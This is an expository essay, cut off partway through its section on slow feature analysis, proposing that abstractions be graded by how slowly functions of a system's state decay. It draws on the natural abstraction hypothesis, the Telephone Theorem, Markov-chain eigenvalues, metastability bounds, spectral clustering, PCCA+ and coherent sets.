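# Approximate Abstractions as Slowly Mixing Modes in World Models

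## Abstractions as information that lasts

An abstraction is a description of something complicated that leaves out most of the detail but still supports useful predictions. The temperature of a gas and the topic of a document are both abstractions. Such descriptions tend to stay true while the details change. The temperature stays roughly the same while every molecule in the gas changes course billions of times a second, and a document can remain about gardening for fifty pages although no two of its sentences are alike.

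This persistence might serve as a measure of how good an abstraction is. One would model the world, or a neural network's internal picture of it, as a random process, find the functions of its state that decay most slowly, and grade each by its rate of decay. Because rates come in degrees, a summary that holds only approximately, or only for a while, can still be graded. Most of the mathematics comes from chemistry and signal processing, where people developed it for other purposes. No single publication appears to state the whole proposal and test it, so the case for it depends on how well results from separate fields fit together.

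Interest in abstraction as a subject of its own comes largely from research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. A natural abstraction is a summary of part of the world that many different learners would converge on because of how the world is structured. The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that such summaries are common. *Natural Abstraction*, an entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, divides the hypothesis into two claims. The first is that, for most systems, the information that matters far from the system is much lower-dimensional than the system itself, so a few numbers can hold it. The second is that a wide variety of minds will learn to use approximately the same summaries. If both claims are true, an AI's internal concepts should be recognisable to people. The hypothesis has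 critics, including Harwood (2024) in *Abstractions are not Natural*.

### The box of gas

Wentworth's standard example, which he used again in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), is a gas in a closed box. The molecules behave much like billiard balls. Suppose a player shoots along a row of frictionless balls of radius R, each a distance L from the next, with a tiny angular error Δθ. The first ball strikes the second off-centre by about LΔθ, and the second sets off with an angular error of about (L/2R)Δθ. If the balls are 3 cm in radius and 60 cm apart, each collision multiplies the error by ten. After six collisions, an error of one millionth of a radian has grown to about one radian, and the original aim no longer helps predict the direction of the next ball.

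A molecule in air collides six times in about a billionth of a second, so an observer with any uncertainty about the starting positions loses the ability to predict individual motions almost immediately. Collisions move energy between molecules but don't change the total energy, the number of molecules or the volume of the box. An observer who knew the total energy to within 1% at the start still knows it to within 1% an hour later. The best available forecast is then the standard statistical distribution of molecular speeds for that energy, number of molecules and volume. This argument depends on the physics of the gas and hardly at all on the observer, which is why Wentworth expects a human and an alien to arrive at the same few numbers.

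A variable can be good even if its error grows, as long as an observer can still use it to tell two different starting points apart later on. For example, if a colony of about 1,000 cells doubles every hour and the first count is off by 1%, the absolute error after ten hours is about a thousand times larger, but the estimate is still off by only 1%.

Many everyday concepts fit poorly with the view that abstractions are information that lasts. The weight of a printed page persists physically, but it is less clear how "humorous" or "accurate" would. An account of an ancient event may be accurate even if no surviving evidence could show whether it is. Wentworth accepts that chaos alone does not produce such concepts. In a wider version of the idea, an abstraction summarises whatever information is relevant "far away" in some suitable sense. He holds that this version would still cover them,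 but that is a conjecture.

### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth generalised the gas example in *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), named after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. M₀ is the original message and Mₙ is the message after n whispers. Each player hears only the previous player, so once Mₙ is known, the earlier messages don't help predict the next one. A sequence with this property is a Markov chain. The mutual information between M₀ and Mₙ is the number of bits by which knowing Mₙ reduces uncertainty about M₀.

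Passing a message along cannot add information about M₀, so the mutual information never increases as n grows. Since it also cannot fall below zero, it must approach a limit. Near that limit, each further pass can lose only a little information, so nearly all that remains carries over from each message to the next. In the long run, information about M₀ is therefore either gone or almost perfectly conserved.

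The theorem also identifies what carries the information that survives. Let fₙ(Mₙ) be P(M₀ | Mₙ), the probabilities that a listener who hears the n-th message should assign to each possible original. If two neighbouring messages contain exactly the same amount of information about M₀, they must give the same probabilities whenever they occur together, so fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁). Lang's *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* states this as an equivalence for variables with finitely many values. Wentworth calls such an equation a deterministic constraint. In the game, the length of the message could supply one if every player gets the length right while garbling the words. In the gas, where the messages are snapshots at successive moments, conservation of energy supplies one.

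Information can last without exact equality at each step, as an example with string shows. Somebody cuts two new pieces of string to match an old one, throws the old one away, and repeats the process with each new piece. Every cut adds an independent random error with standard deviation σ. After n rounds there are 2ⁿ strings, and any one of them is a poor record of the original length, because the errors along its line of descent add up to a standard deviation of σ√n. The average length is a much better record, because the errors of the 2ⁿ cuts in round n mostly cancel and move the average by only about σ/√(2ⁿ), or σ/32 in the tenth round. Over all n rounds, the error in the average has standard deviation σ√(1 − 2⁻ⁿ), which never exceeds σ.

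So the strings retain a fixed amount of information about the original forever, although no step is deterministic. The averages of successive rounds get closer and closer, but the probability that two of them are exactly equal is always zero, so the constraint is deterministic only in the limit. Wentworth suspects that every constraint of this kind works through some sort of averaging over many noisy copies, but he left the question open.

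### What the theorem leaves out

Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, who wrote out a formal proof of this result in 2023, pointed out that the theorem doesn't limit the size of the summary. The function fₙ returns an entire probability distribution, which may be as complicated as the message itself. If every player repeats the message perfectly, the theorem holds and the "summary" is the whole message. Temperature is useful because it is one number that summarizes some 10²³ molecules, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that kind of compression. Wentworth had sometimes cited the theorem as a reason to expect small summaries, and in reply to the critique he agreed that he had claimed too much.

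One reader, in a comment under *The Telephone Theorem*, called the mathematics close to tautological. On this reading, the theorem amounts to two statements: the probabilities one infers from Mₙ are all one needs from Mₙ, and one cannot keep losing information forever. That is a little harsh, since the second statement needs a proof, but the theorem does have gaps. It gives no method for finding the energy, or its counterpart, in an unfamiliar system. It also covers only predictions about the original message, whereas a good abstraction of a nearby object should help predict many different distant things.

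The limit itself causes more trouble for anyone who wants to use the idea. The speed of a rotating gear matters to a person standing a metre away but makes no detectable difference in another galaxy, and nothing about the gear will survive to the heat death of the universe. Taken strictly, the theorem would not count the gear's speed as an abstraction, nor nearly anything else that people talk about. Chan, Lang and Jenner argued that the interesting abstractions are found at finite distances. They suggested that one place to look is a plateau in the information curve, a stretch of distance or time over which the mutual information with the start stays nearly level before it falls again. They also asked whether levels of abstraction are clearly separate or shade into one another, which the theorem cannot settle either.

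Wentworth agreed that finite approximations are the right target, and added that the finite case had turned out harder than he expected. By the end of 2025, he was paraphrasing the theorem more weakly. He wrote in *The Plan − 2025 Update* that information that travels over any nontrivial time or distance must be "approximately conserved". The theory of natural latents offers one way to quantify "approximately", and Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove in *Natural Latents* that its conditions are robust to approximation error. Another way is to measure how fast a quantity decays, which relates more directly to how long information lasts.

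Using a decay rate also avoids part of another complaint in the 2023 critique, about the choice of variables. If two particles are always on the same side of some central point, each one's position contains information about the other's. That shared information can vanish when the particles are described instead by their centre of mass and the distance between them. Physicists consider both descriptions reasonable, so definitions of abstraction that rely on information shared between variables can depend on which description is used. The rate at which a function of the complete state decays is the same in either description. However, one still has to decide what the state includes, which is difficult for a system as open-ended as a conversation.

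A physicist in the online discussion of the critique proposed hydrodynamic variables, such as the local density, momentum and temperature of a fluid, as roughly the right kind of variable. They change slowly because the underlying quantities are conserved locally. Heat, for example, can leave one region only by flowing into the next. The physicist put most emphasis on the fact that these variables have closed equations of motion, which means that their present values are enough to forecast their later values, perhaps with some noise. If a few variables were chosen at random instead, their future would depend on everything left out of the description. Given the hydrodynamic variables, everything else about the fluid is about as random as it can be, so little is lost by ignoring it.

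Heat conduction is a good test of whether such variables form a separate class. A sinusoidal temperature ripple in a solid bar decays exponentially, at a rate inversely proportional to the square of its wavelength, so a ripple twice as wide lasts four times as long. In a large bar, some ripples vanish in microseconds and others last for days. Decay rates describe this range accurately, but no point along it separates detail from abstraction.

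Another participant replied that they had once discussed a similar idea with Wentworth and recalled him saying that he was deliberately doing something different from defining abstractions by predictability, though they allowed that they might have misunderstood. The slow-variable account is related to Wentworth's programme but should not be credited to him. It does bear on a problem that he lists as unsolved. According to *The Plan − 2025 Update*, natural latents may reveal which variables should appear in a high-level law, such as the gas law, but reveal little about the law itself. The slow-variable account uses decay rates, which come from the dynamics, the area where his own tools are weakest.

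### World models

One can look for lasting summaries by studying a physical system directly, or by training a network on data from the system and studying what the network represents. Wentworth pursues both approaches and considers the second much less well understood. The second depends on the notion of a world model, which is a network's internal representation of the state of its environment and, if the network predicts how that state changes, of those changes too.

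People have used the term "world model" loosely. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) propose testable criteria for it. In their example, the world is a real living room with a robot vacuum cleaner in it. A camera takes an image of the room, the first part of the robot's neural network turns the image into internal activations, and the rest of the network turns those activations into motor commands. The candidate world model is the robot's position on a floor plan. The network contains this model if a readout function can compute from the activations the same position that a person would mark on the plan after looking at the room. In practice, the two positions need only agree to a good approximation.

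Both routes have to be simple, which usually means that the readout is linear (a weighted sum of activations) and that a person can understand the step from room to floor plan. Otherwise the definition would be trivial, because a sufficiently complicated readout could compute the floor plan by itself. Accurate output is not enough either. A program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a stored table of move sequences, and Li and colleagues see no use in saying that such a program has a model of the game.

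Three further conditions rule out trivial cases. The model is *learned* if no equally simple readout could extract it from the raw input. It is *emergent* if no equally simple readout could extract it from the output, which means the task did not force the network to represent it. It is *causal* if the network's output depends on it. The example given for the last condition is a network that OpenAI researchers trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One neuron's activation tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. When the researchers held that neuron at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they held it at one, the network wrote positive text.

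The first condition is especially relevant to anything that changes slowly. Li and colleagues cite a theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens about systems that evolve by a fixed rule. If such a system has n dimensions, then under mild conditions 2n + 1 successive measurements of one quantity contain a faithful picture of the whole system. Any sufficiently long window of the input therefore already contains that picture, so finding it inside a network is not by itself evidence of impressive learning. Similarly, a running average of raw data often changes slowly, so finding a slow quantity inside a network is weak evidence about the network until one has checked the input for it.

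These criteria concern the state of the world at one moment. The paper leaves the effects of actions on that state to later work. Measuring persistence also requires a rule for how the state changes.

### A chain with four states

The simplest such rule is a Markov chain with a short list of states. In the whispering game the states were messages. Here the four states, A1, A2, B1 and B2, can represent the positions of a fly in a house with two rooms, A and B. Each room has a left and a right half, and the door between the rooms is almost shut. In each step the fly stays where it is with probability 0.74975, crosses to the other half of the same room with probability 0.24975, and moves to each half of the other room with probability 0.00025. The transition matrix is the table of these probabilities, with a row for each present state and a column for each next state.

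| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.74975 | 0.24975 | 0.00025 | 0.00025 |
| A2 | 0.24975 | 0.74975 | 0.00025 | 0.00025 |
| B1 | 0.00025 | 0.00025 | 0.74975 | 0.24975 |
| B2 | 0.00025 | 0.00025 | 0.24975 | 0.74975 |

A stationary distribution assigns each state a probability that doesn't change after another step. In this chain, each state's stationary probability is one quarter, and the probabilities approach this value from any starting point.

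We can see what lasts on the way there by assigning a number to each state and calculating, from each state, the value expected one step later. The expected values usually form a different pattern from the original, but for a few assignments the pattern keeps its shape and every value shrinks by the same factor. Such an assignment is an eigenfunction of the transition matrix, and the factor is its eigenvalue, λ. After t steps the factor is λᵗ.

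The function "which room" is +1 in both halves of room A and −1 in both halves of room B. From A1, its expected value after one step is 0.74975 + 0.24975 − 0.00025 − 0.00025 = 0.999. From either half of B, it is −0.999, so "which room" is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 0.999. The function "which half of room A" is +1 in A1, −1 in A2 and 0 in both halves of B. From A1, its expected value after one step is 0.74975 − 0.24975 = 0.5, so its eigenvalue is 0.5. The matching function for room B also has eigenvalue 0.5. The fourth eigenfunction has the same value in every state, so its eigenvalue is 1 and it carries no information about where the fly is.

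The relaxation time of a function with eigenvalue λ is the number of steps in which its expected value falls by a factor of e, about 2.72. It equals −1/ln|λ|, which is about 1,000 steps for "which room" and about 1.4 for "which half". The average stay in a room is twice as long as the relaxation time for "which room". The fly leaves its room with probability 0.0005 per step, so it stays for 2,000 steps on average, but the function decays twice as fast as this because each crossing changes it by two units, from +1 to −1.

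If a fly starts in A1, the eigenvalues give the exact probability of finding it in each place at any later time. After t steps, the probability is ¼ + ¼(0.999)ᵗ + ½(0.5)ᵗ for A1, ¼ + ¼(0.999)ᵗ − ½(0.5)ᵗ for A2, and ¼ − ¼(0.999)ᵗ for each half of room B.

| Steps | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7498 | 0.2498 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| 10 | 0.4980 | 0.4970 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 1,000 | 0.3419 | 0.3419 | 0.1581 | 0.1581 |
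| 5,000 | 0.2517 | 0.2517 | 0.2483 | 0.2483 |

After ten steps, the half of the room where the fly started is almost no use for predicting where it is, but its starting room still gives the right room 99.5% of the time. After 5,000 steps, neither is any use. The Telephone Theorem covers only the information that remains as the number of steps goes to infinity. None remains in this chain, so the theorem counts both as information that the process destroys, even though the starting room helps locate the fly for a few hundred steps. The eigenvalues capture this difference, because information lasts longer the closer its eigenvalue is to 1, and at exactly 1 it is conserved. If the door is shut completely, so that the probability of changing rooms is zero, the eigenvalue of "which room" rises from 0.999 to 1.

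An eigenfunction with an eigenvalue this close to 1 is a slow mode. Whether it is slow enough to serve as an abstraction depends on the planning horizon: "which room" is effectively permanent over ten steps, but noise over ten thousand. In this chain, the state labels already show which states share a room, but the eigenfunction can recover the rooms without them. If the four states are numbered in a random order and the table is shuffled to match, the eigenvalues are still 1, 0.999, 0.5 and 0.5, and the signs of the eigenfunction for 0.999 still sort the states into their two rooms.

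## What eigenvalues prove about metastable states

The fly's house is nearly decomposable, a term Ando and Simon (1961) used in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* for systems whose matrix entries are close to zero outside square blocks along the diagonal. They showed that such a system behaves like two simpler systems combined. A set of independent subsystems, one for each block, governs the short run, and a system with a single variable for each block governs the long run. They wanted to justify the common practice of analysing one part of an economy while ignoring its weak links to the rest.

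Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, illustrated the idea with heat. A building has rooms with thick walls, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Temperatures even out between the cubicles of a room long before they do between rooms. From then on, one temperature per room is enough to forecast heat flow.

The four-state chain splits the same way. If we ignore the door, each room is a chain in which the fly crosses to the other half with probability 0.25, so its eigenvalues are 1 and 0.5. If we ignore the halves, the house is a chain in which the fly changes rooms with probability 0.0005, so its eigenvalues are 1 and 0.999. Apart from the duplicate 1s, these are exactly the eigenvalues of the full table.

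The match is exact only because the fly is equally likely to leave a room from either half. Suppose instead that the door joins A2 to B1, that the fly passes through it with probability 0.001 per step from either side, and that it crosses between the halves of a room with probability 0.25. Averaged over the two halves, its probability of leaving a room is still 0.0005, so the two-room summary still predicts an eigenvalue of 0.999, but the true value is 0.999002. *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems* (Courtois, 1975) shows how the accuracy of the approximation depends on the maximum coupling between blocks, ε, and on the properties of the blocks. Here ε is 0.001 and the error in the eigenvalue is about 2ε², which is negligible for most purposes.

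### The spectral expansion

Ando and Simon started from known blocks. People who want to find the blocks from the eigenvalues usually assume that the process is reversible, meaning that in the long run it jumps from x to y as often as from y to x. In symbols, π(x)p(x, y) = π(y)p(y, x), where π is the stationary distribution and p(x, y) is the probability of moving from x to y in one step. The fly meets this condition.

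Deuflhard et al. (2000) prove that a reversible transition matrix has a complete set of eigenvectors that are perpendicular to one another, provided that each state counts in proportion to its stationary probability. For a state that varies continuously, such as the positions of the atoms in a molecule, the transfer operator takes the place of the matrix. It turns any function of the state into the value expected for that function one step later. Zhang and Schütte (2024), in *On finding optimal collective variables for complex systems by minimizing the deviation*, give conditions under which it has the same properties, and they write out the expansion that follows. For any function f of the state and any starting point x,

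E[f(Xₜ) | X₀ = x] = ⟨f⟩ + c₂λ₂ᵗφ₂(x) + c₃λ₃ᵗφ₃(x) + …

Here ⟨f⟩ is the long-run average of f. The functions φ₂, φ₃ and so on are the eigenfunctions in order of decreasing eigenvalue, and each c is the amount of the corresponding eigenfunction in f. The eigenvalue λ₁ is always 1 and belongs to the constant function. For the function that equals 1 in A1 and 0 elsewhere, this expansion is the earlier formula for the probability of finding the fly in A1, ¼ + ¼(0.999)ᵗ + ½(0.5)ᵗ.

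This is the strongest mathematical support for grading abstractions by how quickly they decay. The expansion holds for every f, so it covers every question about the state at a later time. Once the fast terms have decayed, an observer who recorded only the slow modes loses almost no information about that later state.

A house with several rooms also shows why the slow modes should correspond to sets. If the house has m rooms and every door is shut, m eigenvalues equal 1, and their eigenfunctions are constant within each room. If the doors open slightly, one eigenvalue stays at 1, the other m − 1 drop slightly below it, and their eigenfunctions remain nearly constant within each room. All other eigenvalues describe mixing inside rooms. If that mixing is fast, they lie well below the first m, and the spectral gap lies between the two groups. The m eigenvalues include the one equal to 1, so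 for the fly's two rooms they are 1 and 0.999.

The sign of an eigenvalue matters as well as its size. Zhang and Schütte note that a reversible chain can have eigenvalues close to −1, and that these may be important for its long-term behaviour. A chain describing a fly that changed rooms at almost every step would have such an eigenvalue. The fly's starting room would help predict its position for a long time, but neither room would be metastable. A reversible continuous-time process observed at regular intervals has no negative eigenvalues.

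### Bounds on staying put

The argument from shut doors is only a sketch. A theorem by Huisinga and Schmidt (2005), in *Metastability and Dominant Eigenvalues of Transfer Operators*, makes the link quantitative. Klus and Djurdjevac Conrad (2024), in *Dynamical systems and complex networks*, state it as follows. Divide the states into m sets, find for each set the probability that the process is still there (or there again) one lag later, and call the sum of these probabilities D. Then

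1 + δ₂λ₂ + … + δₘλₘ + c ≤ D ≤ 1 + λ₂ + … + λₘ.

The upper bound holds for every division into m sets. This is because D is the trace of the transition matrix restricted to functions that are constant on each set, and no restriction to m dimensions can have a trace larger than the sum of the m largest eigenvalues. The lower bound depends on the division. The quantity δⱼ is the share of the eigenfunction φⱼ's variance that remains after one replaces φⱼ with its average over each set. It equals 1 if φⱼ is constant on every set, and the correction c vanishes when every δⱼ is 1.

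For the fly's two rooms, each staying probability is 0.9995, so D is 1.999. This equals the upper bound of 1 + 0.999, so no other division into two sets can have a larger D. Because "which room" is constant in each room, δ₂ is 1 and the lower bound is also 1.999. Grouping the left halves of both rooms together and the right halves together lowers each staying probability to 0.75 and D to 1.5. "Which room" averages to zero over each of these sets, so δ₂ is 0, the correction is 0.5, and the lower bound is exactly 1.5.

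Splitting room A into its halves gives three sets and raises D to 0.74975 + 0.74975 + 0.9995 = 2.499, which again equals the upper bound, 1 + 0.999 + 0.5. No division into three can do better, yet the fly leaves each half of room A about a quarter of the time. Meeting the bound therefore doesn't prove that the sets are metastable. The gap matters because each additional set raises the upper bound by only the next eigenvalue. If that eigenvalue is far below 1, the fly must often leave at least one of the sets.

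The theorem also covers only half of what "metastable" means. A high D shows that the process rarely moves between sets, but not that it mixes quickly inside them. If a house has four well-separated rooms grouped into two pairs, D can be close to 2 even though a fly takes a long time to move between the rooms in a pair. *Eigenvalue Bounds on Restrictions of Reversible Nearly Uncoupled Markov Chains* (Meerbach, Fischer and Schütte, 2003) proves upper bounds on the second eigenvalue of the chain when it is confined to a single set, which limit how slowly it can mix there. For a fly confined to one of the two rooms, that eigenvalue is about 0.5.

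### Cheeger's inequality

For a division into two, an older result relates the second eigenvalue to the leakiest point of the best cut. Take any set of states with a total stationary probability of at most one half, and find the probability that the process, if it is now in the set, is outside it at the next step. Let h be the smallest value that any such set achieves. Cheeger's inequality, which the geometer Jeff Cheeger first proved for curved surfaces and others later carried over to Markov chains, is

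h²/2 ≤ 1 − λ₂ ≤ 2h.

The fly's best cut separates the rooms, and h is 0.0005. The inequality therefore puts 1 − λ₂ between about 0.0000001 and 0.001, and the true value, 0.001, is at the top of that range. In practice, we more often know the eigenvalue and want the cut. From λ₂ = 0.999 alone, we can conclude that some set leaks no more than about 0.045 per step and that none leaks less than 0.0005. These bounds differ by a factor of about 90, so a second eigenvalue close to 1 guarantees a fairly good cut but not necessarily a very good one.

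The range is wide because a chain can mix slowly even without a barrier. For example, a fly might move along a corridor of 100 cells with no inner walls. At each step it moves one cell left with probability ¼, one cell right with probability ¼, and otherwise stays where it is. If an end wall blocks a move, the fly also stays where it is. The best cut, across the middle, leaks 0.005 per step, ten times as much as the cut between the rooms. Even so, λ₂ is about 0.99975, which is closer to 1 than the rooms' 0.999, and the relaxation time is about 4,050 steps, compared with 1,000 for the rooms. Mixing is slow because the fly has to wander the length of the corridor.

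### Spectral clustering

Data analysts use the same mathematics to cluster static data. They treat the items as points in a network and weight the link between each pair by a similarity score. A random walk on this network chooses each next item with a probability proportional to the weight of the link. A cluster is a group of items in which the walk tends to stay for a long time, so it is a metastable set of the walk. Since the links have no direction, the walk is always reversible.

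Spectral clustering, the standard method, finds the m leading eigenvectors of the walk and uses their m values at each item as that item's coordinates. It then groups the items with an algorithm such as k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of m centres. Textbooks usually describe this in terms of the graph Laplacian, but Klus and Djurdjevac Conrad show that the relevant Laplacian is the identity matrix minus the transition matrix, so its smallest eigenvalues correspond to the walk's largest.

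They also used the recipe on a moving process, a simulated particle in a landscape with four wells. They divided the landscape into a 16 × 16 grid of boxes and estimated the probabilities of moving between boxes from 100,000 observations. The spectrum had four eigenvalues near 1 followed by a gap, and k-means on the eigenfunctions recovered the four wells.

But clusters based on similarity need not match clusters based on movement. Wehlitz, Pavliotis and colleagues (2026), in *Data-driven Reduction of Transfer Operators for Particle Clustering Dynamics*, studied 1,000 particles that attract one another on a ring. The particles gather into a few clumps, which merge until one is left. When the researchers grouped snapshots by similarity, they got the three groups most people would choose: snapshots with three clumps, with two and with one. They then estimated a transition matrix from 1,000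 simulated runs and found a gap in its spectrum after the second eigenvalue, which indicates two metastable sets, with a relaxation time of about 1,900 time units. The boundary between these sets split the two-clump snapshots. Those with the clumps close together were in the same set as the single-clump snapshots, and those with the clumps far apart were in the other.

The second grouping is arguably the better abstraction for prediction, because two clumps that are close together will probably soon merge. It is also harder to describe than "the number of clumps", so slow modes can differ from human categories even in a simple system. The relaxation time deserves some caution because a single clump never split in runs of 2,000 time units, and the researchers had to impose reversibility on the estimated matrix.

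Grouping states by similarity can also separate states that have the same future. *Learning low-dimensional state embeddings and metastable clusters from time series data* (2019) describes a clustering method based on the dynamics and proves bounds on its misclassification rate. One experiment used the layers of a Deep Q-Network, a neural network that learns to play video games, while it played an Atari game. The method matched game states that led to similar events even when their raw data were far apart.

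### From eigenvectors to soft memberships

K-means places every state in exactly one set. PCCA+ (robust Perron cluster cluster analysis), a method from molecular simulation, first uses the geometry of the slow eigenvectors to compute how strongly each state belongs to each set, and forms sharp sets only at the end.

Suppose the spectrum has m eigenvalues near 1. As in spectral clustering, each state becomes a point whose coordinates are its values on the m leading eigenvectors. The first eigenvector is constant, so only the other m − 1 coordinates distinguish the states. For two sets, the points lie on a line segment, and for three they lie in or near a triangle. States deep inside a metastable set cluster near a corner because the slow eigenvectors are nearly constant there, while states in transition lie between the corners. PCCA+ finds the corners and then a linear transformation that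 gives each corner a membership of 1 in its own set and 0 in the others. The same transformation gives every other state memberships that lie between 0 and 1 and add to 1. Assigning each state to the set in which it has the highest membership gives sharp sets.

Looking for corners also solves a problem with reading sets off single eigenvectors. The dynamics determine the family of slow functions, but often not any particular function in it. If three identical rooms are joined by three identical doors, for example, the two slow eigenvalues are equal, and any mixture of their eigenfunctions is also an eigenfunction. Two people who analyse the same chain may therefore get quite different eigenfunctions. Their triangles of points will differ by a rotation or a stretch, but the same states will be at the corners.

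For two sets, the procedure just shifts and scales the second eigenfunction so that it runs from 0 to 1. In the original house, the memberships in room A are 1, 1, 0 and 0. In the version with the door between A2 and B1, they are 1, 0.998, 0.002 and 0, because a fly next to the door is slightly more likely to change rooms soon. In the corridor, membership in the left end falls smoothly from 1 to 0, and is about 0.85 a quarter of the way along and 0.5 in the middle.

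Sikorski, Rabben and colleagues (2024) argue in *Capturing the Macroscopic Behaviour of Molecular Dynamics with Membership Functions* that these functions should replace sets altogether. Their example is a receptor protein that changes from an inactive to an active form. If "inactive" is a set of atomic positions, how long the protein stays inactive depends on where in the set it starts, and a protein near the edge will probably leave sooner. For such a system, the only sets with a single exit rate are the trivial ones, the empty set and the set of all states. A membership function χ of this kind does have a single exit rate, because its expected value after any given lag is aχ + b, with the same constants a and b for every starting point. For the fly's rooms, the expected membership after one step is 0.999χ + 0.0005. The exit rate calculated from these two numbers corresponds to a holding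 time of about 2,000 steps, which agrees with the average stay in a room.

In the corridor, the two approaches give very different times. A visit to the left half lasts only 200 steps on average, because a fly near the middle keeps crossing the line, while the holding time calculated from the soft membership is about 8,100 steps. The longer time is more useful for prediction, since a fly that has just crossed the middle is hardly any closer to the far end than before. But it isn't the time the fly spends in a definite place. Sikorski and colleagues recover that meaning only as the memberships approach 0 and 1.

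An abstraction can be approximate because the distinction it draws fades over time or because that distinction is blurred. Soft membership separates the two, since the eigenvalue measures how long the distinction lasts and the memberships show how sharp it is. These can vary independently. The distinction between the fly's rooms is perfectly sharp but decays in 1,000 steps, while the blurred distinction between the ends of the corridor takes 4,050.

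### Spectra without a gap

The table compares the two buildings. Relaxation times, in steps, are in brackets.

| | House with two rooms | Corridor of 100 cells |
|---|---|---|
| λ₂ | 0.999 (1,000) | 0.99975 (4,050) |
| λ₃ | 0.5 (1.4) | 0.99901 (1,010) |
| λ₄ | 0.5 (1.4) | 0.99778 (450) |
| Leak of the best cut, per step | 0.0005 | 0.005 |
| δ₂ for the best cut | 1 | 0.81 |

The corridor's relaxation times fall in the ratio 1, ¼, 1/9. As with the temperature ripples in a bar, no point separates slow modes from fast ones, so the spectrum gives no reason to divide the corridor into two parts rather than three or ten. The location of a division also matters little. The summed staying probability is 1.9900 with a cut across the middle and 1.9896 with the cut ten cells further left. The slow mode is real, but it corresponds to the fly's rough position along the corridor, which is a quantity rather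 than a category.

Many of the abstractions that people use, such as temperature, are quantities too, so a missing gap isn't evidence against the proposal as a whole. But it does undermine any attempt to count abstractions. δ₂ helps to distinguish the cases. It is 1 in the house, but in the corridor the best two-way division keeps only 81% of the slow mode's variance. Huisinga and Schmidt's bounds are therefore loose in the corridor, placing D between 1.81 and 1.99975.

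In practice, spectra often have no clear gap. Annibale (2020), in *Variational Coarse-graining and Mean First Passage Times in Markov State Models*, lists this as a drawback of choosing states from the spectrum of a simulated molecule, because the number of important states is then a guess. She also objects that these methods look for states in which the molecule spends a lot of time, while the states that control how fast it changes are at the top of the barrier, and it passes through those quickly and rarely. A summary built from long-lived sets could therefore leave them out. The eigenfunctions capture these barrier states better because they take intermediate values there, which is another reason to keep the soft memberships.

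### Dynamics with a direction

Everything so far assumes reversibility, but most of the processes we would like to apply the proposal to are not reversible. A broken egg doesn't reassemble, and a conversation makes little sense backwards. Without reversibility, eigenvalues can be complex and eigenfunctions need not be perpendicular.

Complex eigenvalues often mean that the process moves in cycles. Suppose a fly visits three rooms in a fixed order, moving on with probability 0.99 at each step and otherwise staying where it is. The eigenvalues other than 1 are −0.485 ± 0.857i. Both have size 0.985, which gives a relaxation time of 66 steps. The fly stays in each room for only about one step on average, but its place in the cycle remains predictable for much longer, much as the current season helps to predict next year's weather although no season lasts. *Finding Dominant Structures of Nonreversible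 Markov Processes* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Weber and Schütte) makes the general point that the dominant structures of irreversible processes are often cycles, or mixtures of cycles and metastable sets. The paper extends the spectral methods with the Schur decomposition, which puts a matrix into triangular form using perpendicular vectors even if its eigenvectors are not perpendicular.

Averaging a process with its own time reversal always gives a reversible process, but it can remove the slow structure. For the circling fly, it replaces the complex pair of eigenvalues with the real number −0.485, and the relaxation time drops from 66 steps to 1.4.

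A worse problem arises when the transfer operator is strongly non-normal, which means roughly that its eigenfunctions are far from perpendicular, or too few to build up every function. For example, a chain's state could be the last 100 tosses of a fair coin, with each step adding a new toss and dropping the oldest. After 100 steps nothing remains of the original state, so every eigenvalue λ other than 1 must satisfy λ¹⁰⁰ = 0 and is therefore zero. Each new toss stays in the record for another 99 steps, even though the eigenvalues alone would imply that the chain forgets everything at once.

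The eigenvalues don't capture this because an eigenfunction has to be the same function at both ends of the lag. The newest toss is in first place now and in eleventh place ten steps later, so reading it then requires a different function. We can instead look for a function of the present state and a possibly different function of the later state that correlate as strongly as possible. The correlations of the best pairs are the singular values of the transfer operator, and the functions are its singular functions. For the coin record, the largest singular value after the trivial one is 1 at every lag up to 99 and 0 from 100 onwards, as it should be. For a reversible process, the singular values are the absolute values of the eigenvalues, so using singular values there loses nothing.

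Singular functions identify what Klus and Djurdjevac Conrad call coherent sets. A set of states is coherent if moving it forward by the chosen lag and then backward again gives nearly the same set. The set may move in the meantime, as an eddy can drift across an ocean with most of its water still inside. The operator for this forward-backward step has only real eigenvalues between 0 and 1, which are the squares of the singular values.

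One test added a swirling force to the landscape of four wells, which made the process irreversible and the eigenvalues complex. K-means on the real parts of the eigenfunctions no longer found the wells, but the eigenfunctions of the forward–backward operator did. In another test, one of the wells disappeared over time, and there were four coherent sets at short lags but only three at long lags. A soft clustering method left the boxes between the sets unassigned.

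Coherent sets also have drawbacks. An eigenvalue measured at one lag determines the decay at every multiple of that lag, so a single relaxation time can summarise it. Singular values don't multiply in this way, as the coin record shows, so one has to report them as a curve against the lag. The method can completely miss a set that forms after the start of the interval and dissolves before its end. In a deterministic, reversible system, such as idealised billiard balls, every singular value is 1 because the exact state never loses information. The method can then rank the energy of a gas above the direction of one molecule only if noise or limited measurement precision blurs the state first.

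## Slow feature analysis and what it computes

The spectral methods described so far start from a transition matrix, which we estimate by listing the states and counting the moves between them. Often we have only a recording, such as a video or the activations of a network, in which no state recurs exactly. Wiskott and Sejnowski (2002), in *Slow feature analysis*, described a way to find slow functions from the recording itself, with vision in mind. When a dog runs across a garden, the light reaching each point of the eye changes many times a second, but it is still a dog. A search for slowly changing functions of the light might therefore pick out the dog without labelled examples.

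Slow feature analysis (SFA) takes a signal x(t), usually a long list of numbers for each moment t, and looks for a function g whose output y(t) = g(x(t)) changes as little as possible from one moment to the next. For a signal sampled at regular intervals, the quantity to minimise is the mean squared change,

Δ = ⟨(y(t + 1) − y(t))²⟩,

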